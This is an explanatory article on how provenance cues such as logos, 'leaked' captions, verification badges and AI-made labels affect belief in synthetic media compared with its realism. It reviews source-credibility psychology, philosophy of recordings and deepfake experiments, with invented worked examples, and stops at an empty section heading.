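# Provenance framing: how claimed sources and labels change belief in synthetic media

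## What provenance framing is

Provenance framing is the information that accompanies a piece of content and indicates where it came from. Examples include a logo in the corner of a video, the word "leaked" in a caption, a tick beside an account name and a notice that AI generated an image. A fake recording usually reaches people with some claim about its origin, and it is an open question how much of their belief comes from that claim and how much from the quality of the fake.

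In an invented forty-second audio clip, a finance minister tells an aide that the government will freeze pensions after the election. One listener gets the clip in a group chat with no caption. Another finds it on a social media account, labelled "leaked audio". A third hears it on a page with a national broadcaster's logo. The file is identical in all three cases and only its stated origin differs, but most people would expect some of these listeners to be more convinced than others.

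If the clip is fake, it is synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI made or altered. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency, uses a slightly wider definition that includes significant alteration by any algorithm. "Altered" needs care because ordinary phones now sharpen photographs with AI. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose counting an item as synthetic, for a given question, only when a generative step materially changed what the question is about. By that test, the minister's clip is still genuine for anyone asking what the minister said if software only removed the hiss, but not if it turned "review" into "freeze".

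Realism, which some papers call output fidelity, is how closely synthetic content resembles a genuine recording or document, judged from the content alone. In the clip, it would depend on the breathing, the echo of the room and the way the minister swallows the ends of words. Even the most realistic content does not establish its own origin.

Provenance is where content came from and what people and software did to it before it reached the audience. C2PA (2025), an industry body that writes technical standards for recording such histories, defines it as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. A provenance frame is anything that gives the audience information, true or false, about where the content came from.

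A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that states how somebody made and edited it. C2PA's version, the Content Credential, holds a set of statements (for example, that a certain tool created or edited the file), a structure that ties those statements to a signer, and a digital signature. A cryptographic link binds the record to one exact file, so any later change to the file invalidates it. Software can then check that nobody has tampered with the record and that the signer is on a list of trusted parties. It can't check whether the statements are true, and C2PA says explicitly that Content Credentials don't judge this. A valid record on the minister's clip might establish that a particular phone captured the sound on a Tuesday morning, but not whether the phone was near the minister or near a loudspeaker. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) makes the same distinction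 between documenting how a file was made and verifying that the event took place. A record has no effect on an audience until people see it, and it becomes a frame when a platform displays it as a badge that they notice.

Jia and colleagues write an item as $x = (p, r, c)$, where $p$ is the content a person can inspect, $r$ is the records that come with it and $c$ is the surrounding context. They write the item's hidden history as a sequence of operations, $H$. For everyone who listens to the minister's clip, $p$, $H$ and the empty $r$ are the same, but $c$ differs. A frame is a part of $c$ that describes $H$, correctly or not.

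### Five kinds of frame

Some frames name a publisher or a speaker, as the broadcaster's logo does. Falsely attributing media to a reputable source is called source misattribution.

Other frames give a story of how the material got out. "Leaked", "secret" and "hidden camera" often name no source, but they offer a reason why nobody can name one and perhaps a reason for bad sound. Experimenters sometimes build such a story into their material without testing it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fictional official who, secretly filmed in a bar, seemed to admit to taking a bribe. Everyone in those experiments saw the secret filming, so the comparisons don't measure its effect.

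A verification mark is a tick, badge or line of text that vouches for an item's origin without necessarily stating it. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) put such a label on both genuine and synthetic speech and found no main effect on how well 47 listeners spotted the synthetic parts.

The European Union's AI Act has required an "AI-made" label on deepfakes (realistic synthetic recordings of people doing or saying what they never did) since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). According to the review of the field in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), researchers distinguish process labels, which describe how someone produced the content, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. Labelling some content "AI-made" may also lead people to believe unlabelled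 content more, which is called the implied authenticity effect.

The remaining kind is an accusation that the material is fake, which may come from a fact-checker, a platform, a political opponent or the person in the recording. Unlike an "AI-made" label, which can accompany accurate content (a news site can illustrate a true story with a generated picture), an accusation of fakery implies that the event did not happen as shown. The accusation can be false, and a person who escapes genuine evidence by calling it fake gains what scholars call the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky reproduced such a false accusation in the laboratory by telling some participants that an authentic video had been "flagged as a deepfake".

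One post can carry several provenance cues at once. For example, "leaked audio, verified by our newsroom" contains three. An experiment that adds the whole phrase can measure its overall effect but not how much each part contributes.

### Genuine, true, persuasive

Studies of synthetic media often measure one outcome and draw conclusions about another. Perceived authenticity is the belief that a file is genuine, while claim belief is the belief that what it says or shows is true. Attitude is how the audience feels about the subject, such as whether listeners think worse of a minister after hearing a recording.

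A recording can be authentic while the claim attached to it is false. Suppose the minister's clip is a genuine recording of the minister rehearsing for a debate and playing the opposition leader, but a caption presents it as a private conversation from last night. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of misinformation that uses images, calls the equivalent with pictures a context manipulation, in which a false claim about what an image shows or where it comes from, including its date or circumstances, accompanies an image that is often completely unmodified. NIST notes that technical authentication checks in general can pass a genuine item that somebody has taken out of context, and that the pass then creates a false sense of trust.

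A synthetic file can also carry a true claim, as when an activist who holds a real cabinet minute about the pension freeze has a cloned voice read it aloud. A frame that accurately describes the file as synthetic can then mislead people about the claim. *Unspectacular Feed* reports a study in which labels on AI-generated images made participants more sceptical of true claims that the images illustrated. Attitudes can also differ from beliefs. A listener may conclude that the recording is fake and the freeze is made up but still like the minister a little less, while a loyal supporter may believe the claim and forgive the freeze.

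Clark and Lewandowsky asked separately "Do you think John Carter is guilty of a crime?" and "Do you think the video is a deepfake?", each on a scale from −3 to +3. Many people who accepted that the video was fake still leaned towards guilty. Their first experiment also had an item that combined the two questions, "Do you think the video shows what actually happened?", which participants read in several ways. Some answered about sound effects that covered part of the speech, some objected that the video showed a man describing an event rather than the event itself, and some judged whether he was telling the truth. The researchers set the item aside as uninterpretable. Many experiments rely on a single question about whether a post is "credible" or "accurate", which carries a similar risk.

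Belief also differs from discernment, which is the difference between belief in true or genuine items and belief in false or fake ones. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* points out that the two can change independently. If people rate genuine clips 5 out of 7 on average and fakes 4, their discernment is 1. A frame that lowers every rating by a point leaves discernment at 1. People then believe fakes less, but they also believe genuine clips less and are no better at telling the two apart.

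### The claim and what would count as evidence

The hypothesis is that provenance frames change belief in synthetic media more than realism does. If so, people should believe a crude fake under a trusted logo more than a polished fake with no source or label. Theories of trust and testimony would have to explain why a stated origin might affect belief that much.

The best evidence on whether framing affects belief more than realism does would come from experiments that vary the frame and the realism of the same item independently and compare the effects. Crude fakes that spread widely with a strong story behind them would also support the hypothesis, though records of such cases favour fakes that somebody noticed and checked. The hypothesis would be weakened if randomly varied frames made little difference, or if improving the fake had more effect than improving the caption. A subtler problem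 would arise if frames worked only on fakes that already pass as real. Realism would then be a precondition for framing to work, and calling the frame the stronger factor would be misleading.

Much of the existing research can't settle this, because it varies only the label or only the actual source. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual design in research on AI labels, in which experimenters attach different source labels to items that are all human-made. This design can estimate the effect of the label but not of the actual source, and it never tests AI-made items labeled as human-made. Studies of deepfake quality that use no captions can't estimate the effect of labels.

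Framing and realism are not the only influences. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* includes outside corroboration, along with visual plausibility and publication framing, among the things that shape whether people treat an image as proof. Prior opinion of the minister presumably matters a good deal too. The hypothesis is only that framing matters more than realism, so it could still hold if corroboration mattered more than both.

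### Reading the experiments

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, because a listener who has heard a clip captioned "leaked audio" can't also hear it for the first time without the caption. A randomized experiment instead compares two groups, with chance deciding who sees the caption. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their belief is due to the caption or to luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck alone would be likely to produce.

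A factorial experiment varies two or more things at once. In *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, a set of reporting rules for medical trials, Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023) call each thing that varies a factor and its versions levels. An experiment with two levels of realism and two of framing for the minister's clip would randomly assign each listener to one of four groups. The averages below are invented and use a belief scale from 1 to 7.

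| | No caption | "Leaked audio" |
|---|---|---|
| Crude voice clone | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Polished voice clone | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The caption adds 1.5 points whichever clone people hear, and the better clone adds 1.0 whichever caption they see. These are the main effects. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. If the caption had added 0.2 points for the crude clone and 2.8 for the better one, its average effect would still be 1.5, but that would be far from its effect on either clone. Kahan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the interaction along with each main comparison.

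Studies use different scales, so researchers convert differences into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of answers in a sample, roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Dividing the gap between two groups by the SD gives Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

If answers within each group have an SD of 1.5, the caption's effect is $d = 1.0$ and the clone's is $d = 0.67$. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the customary benchmarks of 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large, but warns that they are arbitrary. With $d = 0.5$, a random person from the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Small studies have wide 95% confidence intervals, the ranges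 of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. One comparison in Clark and Lewandowsky has $d = 0.60$ with an interval from 0.14 to 1.05, which runs from below small to well above large. Because intervals are this wide, a null result from a few dozen people doesn't show that a frame has no effect.

Eta squared ($\eta^2$) is the share of all the variation in people's answers that goes with a given factor:

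$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared distances from an average. In the invented experiment, with equal groups, the caption accounts for about 18% of the variation and the clone for about 8%. Nearly three quarters of the variation comes from differences between listeners that neither factor explains. Many papers instead report partial eta squared, which leaves the other factors out of the denominator. Here it is 0.20 for the caption and 0.10 for the clone. The usual benchmarks for small, medium and large values of eta squared are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14.

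Within one experiment, shares of variance are a fair way to compare the effects of framing and realism, but they depend on what the experimenter chose to compare. If the crude clone is replaced with one nearly as good as the polished one, so that realism is worth 0.2 points instead of 1.0, realism's share drops from 8% to less than half a percent. By this measure, the caption goes from a little over twice as important as realism to more than fifty times as important, although listeners respond to captions exactly as they did before. The same caution applies to Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, where the warning had a partial eta squared of 0.122 on judgements of guilt and the video had 0.029. The two versions of the video were an authentic recording and a face-swap, so the video's small figure may only mean that the face-swap was a good one.

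## Why a claimed origin should affect belief

Psychologists studied claimed origins long before synthetic media existed, by putting different names on the same piece of writing. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students a booklet of four short articles, each ending with the name of an author or periodical. One article asked whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some booklets attributed it to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had called trustworthy in a survey five days earlier, and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had called trustworthy. The experimenters had prepared the articles themselves, so the study tested what happens when somebody attaches a respected name to text that came from elsewhere.

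Under trusted names, a net 23.0% of readings moved the student's opinion towards the article's conclusion (the share that moved towards it minus the share that moved away). Under distrusted names, the figure was 6.6%. The students learned about as many facts either way, getting 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions right. Hovland and Weiss concluded that a distrusted name interferes with accepting a message but not with learning it. The gap varied widely by article. For the submarine article it was 36.0% to zero, but an article on the future of cinemas changed opinions slightly more when it was credited to a gossip columnist than to *Fortune* magazine. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so each figure for a single article comes from 25 to 36 readings.

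Every article in the experiment had a named source, so the results can't show whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or *Pravda*'s reduced it. Hovland and Weiss suspected that distrust accounted for most of the difference. This matters for the minister's clip, because a forger who adds a broadcaster's logo needs people to believe the clip more than they would with no caption. The experiment also measured opinions on a topic, and participants had no reason to doubt that the articles were real. A logo on a clip, however, gives viewers a reason to trust both the recording and what the minister says in it.

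Psychologists usually call a source credible when people think it is both expert and trustworthy, as a Macmillan social psychology textbook defines it. Hovland and Weiss asked only about trustworthiness. The source of a recording can easily have one quality without the other. A friend who forwards the minister's clip may be honest but unable to recognise a cloned voice. A forensic laboratory paid by the opposition may have the skill but not be trusted. A newsroom that employs people to check footage has some claim to both, which presumably makes it a useful source to name falsely.

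### Shortcuts and scrutiny

Many readers are influenced by the name on an article even when they could judge it on its merits. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, offered an explanation. People can process a message systematically, by weighing its arguments, or heuristically, by applying a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right", to something easy to notice. Applying a rule takes less effort but leads to more mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to process systematically when they had a reason to care about being right.

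Chaiken tested this on undergraduates who read an interview with a university administrator. The administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal that students tended to oppose, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Among students who expected to discuss the same proposal at a second session, six arguments persuaded more than two did, and the administrator's likeability made no difference. Among students who expected to discuss something else, the likeable administrator was more persuasive, and the number of arguments made no difference. In a second experiment, among students with little stake in the topic, one argument from a likeable person persuaded more than five from an unlikeable one. These experiments varied likeability rather than credibility, but Chaiken cites earlier ones in which credibility also mattered only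 when people had little at stake.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model makes nearly the same division. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) summarises it as a central route, on which people evaluate the content of a message, and a peripheral route, on which they form an attitude from loose associations with things like an attractive spokesperson or the font colour.

Both theories predict that a provenance frame will have most influence on people who are half-watching, as many people are when they scroll through a feed. A pensioner with money at stake should attend more to the minister's words. But these theories are about arguments, and attention helps with arguments because a second reading exposes weak ones. Listening again to a good voice clone may expose nothing, so a careful listener might sensibly ask who released it. Sundar allows for this, noting that people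 also use heuristics as analytical tools when they process information systematically. A large framing effect therefore doesn't by itself show that people are being lazy.

Part of Sundar's own MAIN model of digital media counts against the hypothesis. MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four features of digital technology. Each feature provides cues that trigger heuristics, which people use to judge credibility. Under the realism heuristic, people are more likely to trust audio and video than text because audio and video resemble the real world more closely. If so, a polished fake should convince people by how it looks and sounds, with or without a caption. But the model also includes an authority heuristic, under which an official or expert source confers credibility directly. Sundar doesn't specify the relative weight of the two heuristics, so the model doesn't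 predict whether a crude fake with a logo would be more convincing than a polished fake without one.

Sundar reports mixed evidence for the realism heuristic. In several studies, college-age participants rated text, or text with pictures, more favourably than audio or video. These studies all used educational or informational material, and Sundar suspects that participants carried over an old association between newspapers and strict editing. If so, this was a kind of provenance effect, because the format reminded people of a type of publisher.

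The heuristic also concerns the difference between video and text, not between good and poor fake videos, so applying it to output fidelity requires an extra assumption. Each improvement in quality might add a little belief, or the heuristic might operate only once a clip looks real enough, after which further improvement would add nothing.

Other source cues can outweigh authority. Sundar describes an experiment with identical online news stories in which participants liked the stories more, and rated them higher in quality, if they believed that other users rather than news editors had chosen them. Sundar attributes this to a bandwagon heuristic ("if others think this is a good story, so should I"). Other researchers have proposed a secrecy heuristic, which may explain some of the appeal of the word "leaked".

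### The sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later. Agreement with the articles under trusted names had fallen by a net 10.7 percentage points, while agreement with those under distrusted names had risen by 7.4, which left the two almost equal. The rise is an example of the sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence after a delay because people's reason for discounting it weakens. More than half of the students could still recall the names, so forgetting alone did not explain the change. Hovland and Weiss thought the name no longer came to mind unprompted when the students were asked about submarines.

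Other researchers had great trouble reproducing the effect. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) distinguishes an absolute sleeper effect, in which agreement with the discounted message rises, from a relative one, in which the trusted source loses its advantage without any such rise. An earlier series of seven tests, with 656 people, had found only the relative kind. Pratkanis and colleagues then ran 16 computer-based experiments containing 26 tests, and got a significant absolute effect in five. In four of those five, the discounting information came after the message. The average effect was $d = 0.065$ when the discounting information came after the message and slightly below zero when it came before or alongside.

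They found a larger effect with a longer delay. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and an editor's note saying that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. When the note came after the article, students' agreement with the article started close to that of people who had never read it, then rose over six weeks ($d = 0.30$). When the note came first, agreement didn't rise. At six weeks, only 8.4% of the students could correctly recall what the note had said.

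Pratkanis and colleagues conclude that the sleeper effect is reliable only if people pick out the important arguments in the message, see the discounting information afterward, and then immediately rate how trustworthy the source is. The message must also be persuasive on its own, and the discounting information must cancel that persuasion at first, then lose its influence while the message still has some. They explain the effect by differential decay: the message and the discounting information have opposing influences and are poorly connected in memory, and the discounting information fades faster.

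Most provenance frames don't meet the timing requirement, because a logo, caption or "AI-made" label is normally there when the clip starts playing. Fact-checkers usually expose a clip after people have seen it, so the theory predicts that the effect of an exposure fades more than the effect of a label. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the idea to warnings on false news, where a reader who sees the story again without its "disputed" tag may come to believe it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* predicts more specifically that people who learn early who is speaking build that into their mental model of the event. People who learn it late should store it as a separate memory, which stops affecting their agreement once the link decays, perhaps within 45 minutes.

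The experiments by Hovland and Weiss and by Pratkanis and colleagues used written text, and people may remember a vivid clip differently. But the four-week result suggests that any study that measures belief straight after showing a frame may not capture the frame's later effect.

### Recordings and testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether a claimed origin should affect belief in a recording. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from testimony, which is learning something because another person says so. People who testify imply that they are sincere and competent (close to what psychologists call trustworthiness and expertise), and they risk their reputations if they are not. Rini argues that recordings act as an "epistemic backstop" that helps keep testimony reliable. They correct false testimony afterwards, as when a tape from June 1972 revealed Richard Nixon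 ordering the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry. They also discourage false testimony, because speakers know that somebody may have recorded the event.

A recording can play this role only if it has some authority that testimony lacks. Rini draws on the philosophy of photography to explain that authority, using the example of Queen Victoria's dog Looty, who was painted in 1861 and photographed in 1865. Anyone who learns about Looty from the painting depends on the painter's skill and honesty. Kendall Walton held that anyone looking at the photograph literally sees the dog. Dan Cavedon-Taylor makes the more modest claim that photographs give perceptual knowledge, as ordinary seeing does, while paintings give only testimonial knowledge. One reason to think so is that people can learn things from a photograph that the photographer never noticed, such as a stranger in the background.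 *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* describes as widely held the view that photographs and videos provide perceptual evidence, which has more authority than testimony. On this view, the content is evidence in its own right, and an audience is not mistaken to focus on it and ignore the caption.

Rini fears that deepfakes will reduce recordings to testimony, making them "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator". Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports the same worry, that people will have only the messenger's reputation to rely on.

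Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, thinks this overstates the change, because video always drew part of its evidential power from its source. Harris argues that an audience may reject even the most realistic video if it comes from a dubious source, and accept a weak one from a source it trusts. This is very nearly the hypothesis about frames and realism, but Harris offers it as a premise in an argument about evidence, not as an experimental result. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, an essay for the magazine *Psyche*, Harris supports it with older forms of deception. People could always mislead with video by changing its speed, hiring a lookalike or misdescribing the occasion. The same footage of the 1969 Moon landing convinced most of those who trusted the broadcasters, while some who distrusted them concluded it was staged.

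*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that trust in a recording depends on the whole practice of making and sharing recordings, including whether that practice punishes cheats, rather than on seeing for oneself or taking one person's word. Reading a thermometer likewise depends on the people who design, operate and maintain thermometers, but not on any one of them. As historical evidence, Habgood-Coote cites the photographer Eugène Appert, who in 1871 produced pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune using posed actors and the pasted-on heads of real Communards. People bought them as prints and postcards. Newspapers routinely altered photographs in the 1880s. Trust in news photographs grew as photographers built a professional identity around not faking them, even though faking had always been possible. On this account, deepfakes make recordings less reliable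 but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence.

Both critics treat a recording's origin as a proper reason for believing it. Habgood-Coote points out that Rini could take Harris's reply as a concession, because if viewers have to rank videos by source, then video has already lost its independent standing and can't serve as a check on what sources say. The argument is hard to settle, partly because it mixes the question of how people should have treated recordings with the question of how they did. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, claims that how believable people find visual misinformation does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. This is a claim about actual audiences, so testing it requires experiments.

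### How much a name is worth

Don Fallis, another philosopher in this debate, puts the problem in terms of quantity. Videos used to carry a lot of information about whether an event had happened, and they carry less as fakes spread. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. It starts from the odds that a clip is genuine before anyone examines it, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each cue, which is how often the cue appears on genuine clips divided by how often it appears on fakes:

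$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{cues})}{P(\text{fake}\mid\text{cues})} = \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fake})}\times\frac{P(\text{look}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{look}\mid\text{fake})}\times\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{fake})}$$

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that genuine and fake clips are equally common, and that 95% of genuine clips look and sound convincing, as do 19% of crude fakes. A convincing clip is then five times as likely to be genuine as fake, which gives a probability of 5/6, or about 83%, that it is genuine. If better generators raise the share of convincing fakes to 90%, the ratio drops to about 1.06 and the probability to 51%, so a convincing look and sound is now almost no evidence that a clip is genuine.

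If a reputable outlet's name appears on 40% of genuine clips and 10% of fakes, a ratio of 4, then seeing the name raises the probability that a convincing clip is genuine from 51% to about 81%. If forgers respond by putting the name on 40% of their fakes too, the ratio falls to 1 and the probability returns to 51%.

| Fakes in circulation | Look | Name | Probability that a convincing clip is genuine |
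|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 5 | not considered | 83% |
| Good | 1.06 | not considered | 51% |
| Good, 10% with the name | 1.06 | present: 4 | 81% |
| Good, 10% with the name | 1.06 | absent: 0.67 | 41% |
| Good, 40% with the name | 1.06 | present: 1 | 51% |

So a listener who relies on the name can be reasonable and still be easy to exploit. Out of 1,000 genuine clips and 1,000 good fakes, 380 genuine clips and 90 fakes are convincing and carry the outlet's name, so a listener does well to trust the name. After the forgers adapt, the number of such fakes rises to 360, and the chance that a convincing, named clip is genuine falls from 81% to 51%. A listener who hasn't heard about the change still assumes 81%. This also harms the outlet, because listeners now have no more reason to believe its genuine clips than anonymous ones.

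An outlet's name is useful evidence only while forgers find it hard to use. Harris discusses a July 2020 case in which hackers promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users. Harris argues that getting a fake into a trusted channel is still much harder than making one, and that better security can increase the difference. In the example, if the outlet could keep its name off all but 2% of fakes, the name's ratio would be 20 and the probability about 95%. Anyone can type a broadcaster's name into a caption, so a typed name should have a much lower ratio than a post from the broadcaster's own account.

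The multiplication assumes that look and name are independent among genuine clips and among fakes. That may well be false, since a forger who works hard on the voice will probably work hard on the logo too. In that case, a clip with both cues deserves less belief than the table shows. More importantly, the example calculates how much weight the cues deserve, so it supports the hypothesis only if audiences have noticed that realism is now weaker evidence. People who learned to trust recordings when fakes were crude may still be applying the old ratio of 5.

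### More belief without better judgment

Signal detection theory separates a frame that shifts belief in genuine and fake clips alike from one that helps people to tell them apart. It supposes that each clip gives the listener some inner impression of genuineness, stronger on average for genuine clips but overlapping with the impression that fakes give. The listener calls a clip genuine when the impression passes a certain bar. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in SDs. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means that the listener leans towards "genuine". Both come from the share of genuine clips that people call genuine, $H$, and the share of fakes that they call genuine, $F$:

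$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hear a set of unmarked clips and judge 70% of the genuine ones and 60% of the fakes to be genuine. Other people hear the same clips, each with a "verified" badge, and judge 85% of the genuine ones and 78% of the fakes to be genuine.

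| | Genuine clips called genuine | Fakes called genuine | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 70% | 60% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Badge | 85% | 78% | 0.26 | −0.90 |

The badge barely changed sensitivity, which was already poor, but it shifted the criterion a long way, making people readier to call any clip genuine. An experiment using only fakes would show an 18-point rise in belief in them, while one using only genuine clips would show a 15-point gain in justified trust. The simple measure of discernment, which subtracts the percentage of fakes believed from the percentage of genuine clips believed, falls from 10 points without the badge to 7 with it. This drop arises mostly because percentages bunch together as they approach 100, though it looks like a small loss of judgment.

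Whether the shift reduces accuracy depends on how many of the clips are fake. If half are fake, accuracy falls slightly, from 55% to 53.5%. If one in ten is fake, accuracy rises from 67% to about 79%, although a listener who called every clip genuine would score 90%.

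## Experiments on how much realism matters

Experimenters can test the hypothesis that frames matter more than realism by keeping a fake's stated origin the same and varying how it looks and sounds. If the hypothesis is right, belief should change only a little. Some experimenters have presented the same falsehood in video, audio and text, while others have used one medium and varied the recording's quality.

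### One scandal in several formats

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren to perform invented scandals in a kitchen. Industry partners helped turn the performances into deepfakes. In autumn 2020, a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans scrolled through a mock Facebook feed of real stories about that year's Democratic presidential primary, in which Warren had run. The researchers randomly added to each feed a scandal (as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text), a skit by the undisguised impersonator, a real attack advert or nothing.

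The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a press release about the study. The text had no face or voice, so a convincing recording apparently added nothing to belief in the scandal. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the experiment didn't vary the frame. The plausibility of the scandal, or dislike of Warren, could explain the 42%.

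Nieman Lab reported on an earlier draft of the paper, whose figures differ slightly (47% for video, 48% for audio and 43% for text). In that draft, 30% of those who saw the undisguised skit thought it was probably real, 17 points fewer than for the deepfake of the same performer. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing quality, but the skit both had a less realistic face and made it plain that the performer was an impersonator, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

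The results for attitudes are less clear. In the draft, people who saw the deepfake rated Warren 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw no scandal, 2.9 points lower than those who read the text, and 2.6 points lower than those who heard the audio. If format made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least as large as the last two about 6% and 9% of the time. Barari and colleagues treat these as null results, but the data are also compatible with video doing slightly more damage. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found a clearer difference among 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal caused substantial reputational damage, and text-only fakes did not.

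The Warren deepfakes needed industry partners and a professional performer. In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools, then compared them with synthetic audio and with text. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the targets included Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald. Among 443 people, the student's videos caused false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text.

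There are few other studies of this kind. For *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in April 2024 and found only 22 papers that tested what deepfakes do to beliefs, memories or behaviour. Six compared deepfakes with older kinds of misinformation. Two found deepfakes more credible and vivid than text, two found them no more credible, and two found them no better at creating false memories. None of the 22 papers examined technical quality, and only four reported checking their deepfakes' credibility as a proxy for it. A null result from any of the other 18 could mean either that video makes a false claim no more persuasive or that the video was poor.

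### Believing a fake and spotting one

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), by Matthew Groh and colleagues, seems to contradict the Warren experiment. It reports five preregistered experiments on 2,215 people. The researchers wrote false speeches for Donald Trump and Joe Biden, had voice actors read them, and used software to match the lips in real footage to the new words. In the first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches, half of them fabricated, each in a randomly chosen format. Accuracy was 57% for transcripts, 64% for silent video, 81% for audio and 86% for video with sound. If people had no bias towards answering "real" or "fake", the figures for transcripts and video with sound correspond to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.35 and 2.2.

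Video helped people to recognise fakes, yet the Warren video fooled as many people as the text did. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Barari and colleagues measured belief in a false scandal, with no genuine scandal for comparison, so their result is only the $F$ of signal detection, the share of fakes that people take for real. Groh and colleagues measured accuracy over genuine and fabricated speeches together. Accuracy can improve while $F$ stays the same if people believe genuine speeches more when they can see and hear them. Groh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to believe that an event had happened after watching it than after reading about it. Because accuracy can improve without any fall in belief in fakes, a real-or-fake test is a poor substitute for a measure of belief when assessing safety.

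Some tension remains, because Groh and colleagues also found a fall in $F$. In their third experiment, with 1,006 people, participants recognised fabricated speeches 27 points more often from video with sound than from a transcript. Participants were looking for fakes, unlike people scrolling through a feed, which probably explains part of the difference between the studies. The fakes also differed. Groh and colleagues suggest that some viewers in Barari's experiments noticed distortions or signs of satire, or didn't find video more credible because they knew how easy it is to manipulate. Video could then gain belief because it seems like direct evidence and lose about as much because of its visible flaws, making it about as believable as text.

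In their last experiment, Groh and colleagues didn't mention authenticity. They asked 200 people what came to mind after each item and counted the answers that expressed suspicion.

| Format | Fabricated speeches that drew suspicion | Genuine speeches that drew suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% |

Fabricated videos drew more suspicion than fabricated transcripts here too, but about two thirds of the responses to them contained no hint of doubt.

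Both sets of experiments used old generators. The Warren deepfakes date from 2020, and Groh's best ones used 2023 methods that altered the mouth in existing footage of somebody facing the camera. Newer systems generate whole scenes from a written description or animate a single photograph, two of the methods that *Synthetic Realities* compares with real footage. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) describes current output as closely resembling real scenes and reports that it disrupts people's confidence in authentic videos. According to *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people without structured training now often perform at around chance on deepfake videos, so 86% is probably too high an estimate of accuracy on today's fakes. If visible flaws were the reason video was only as believable as text, a fake without them could be more believable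 than text, and the Warren result doesn't rule that out.

### Better and worse versions of the same thing

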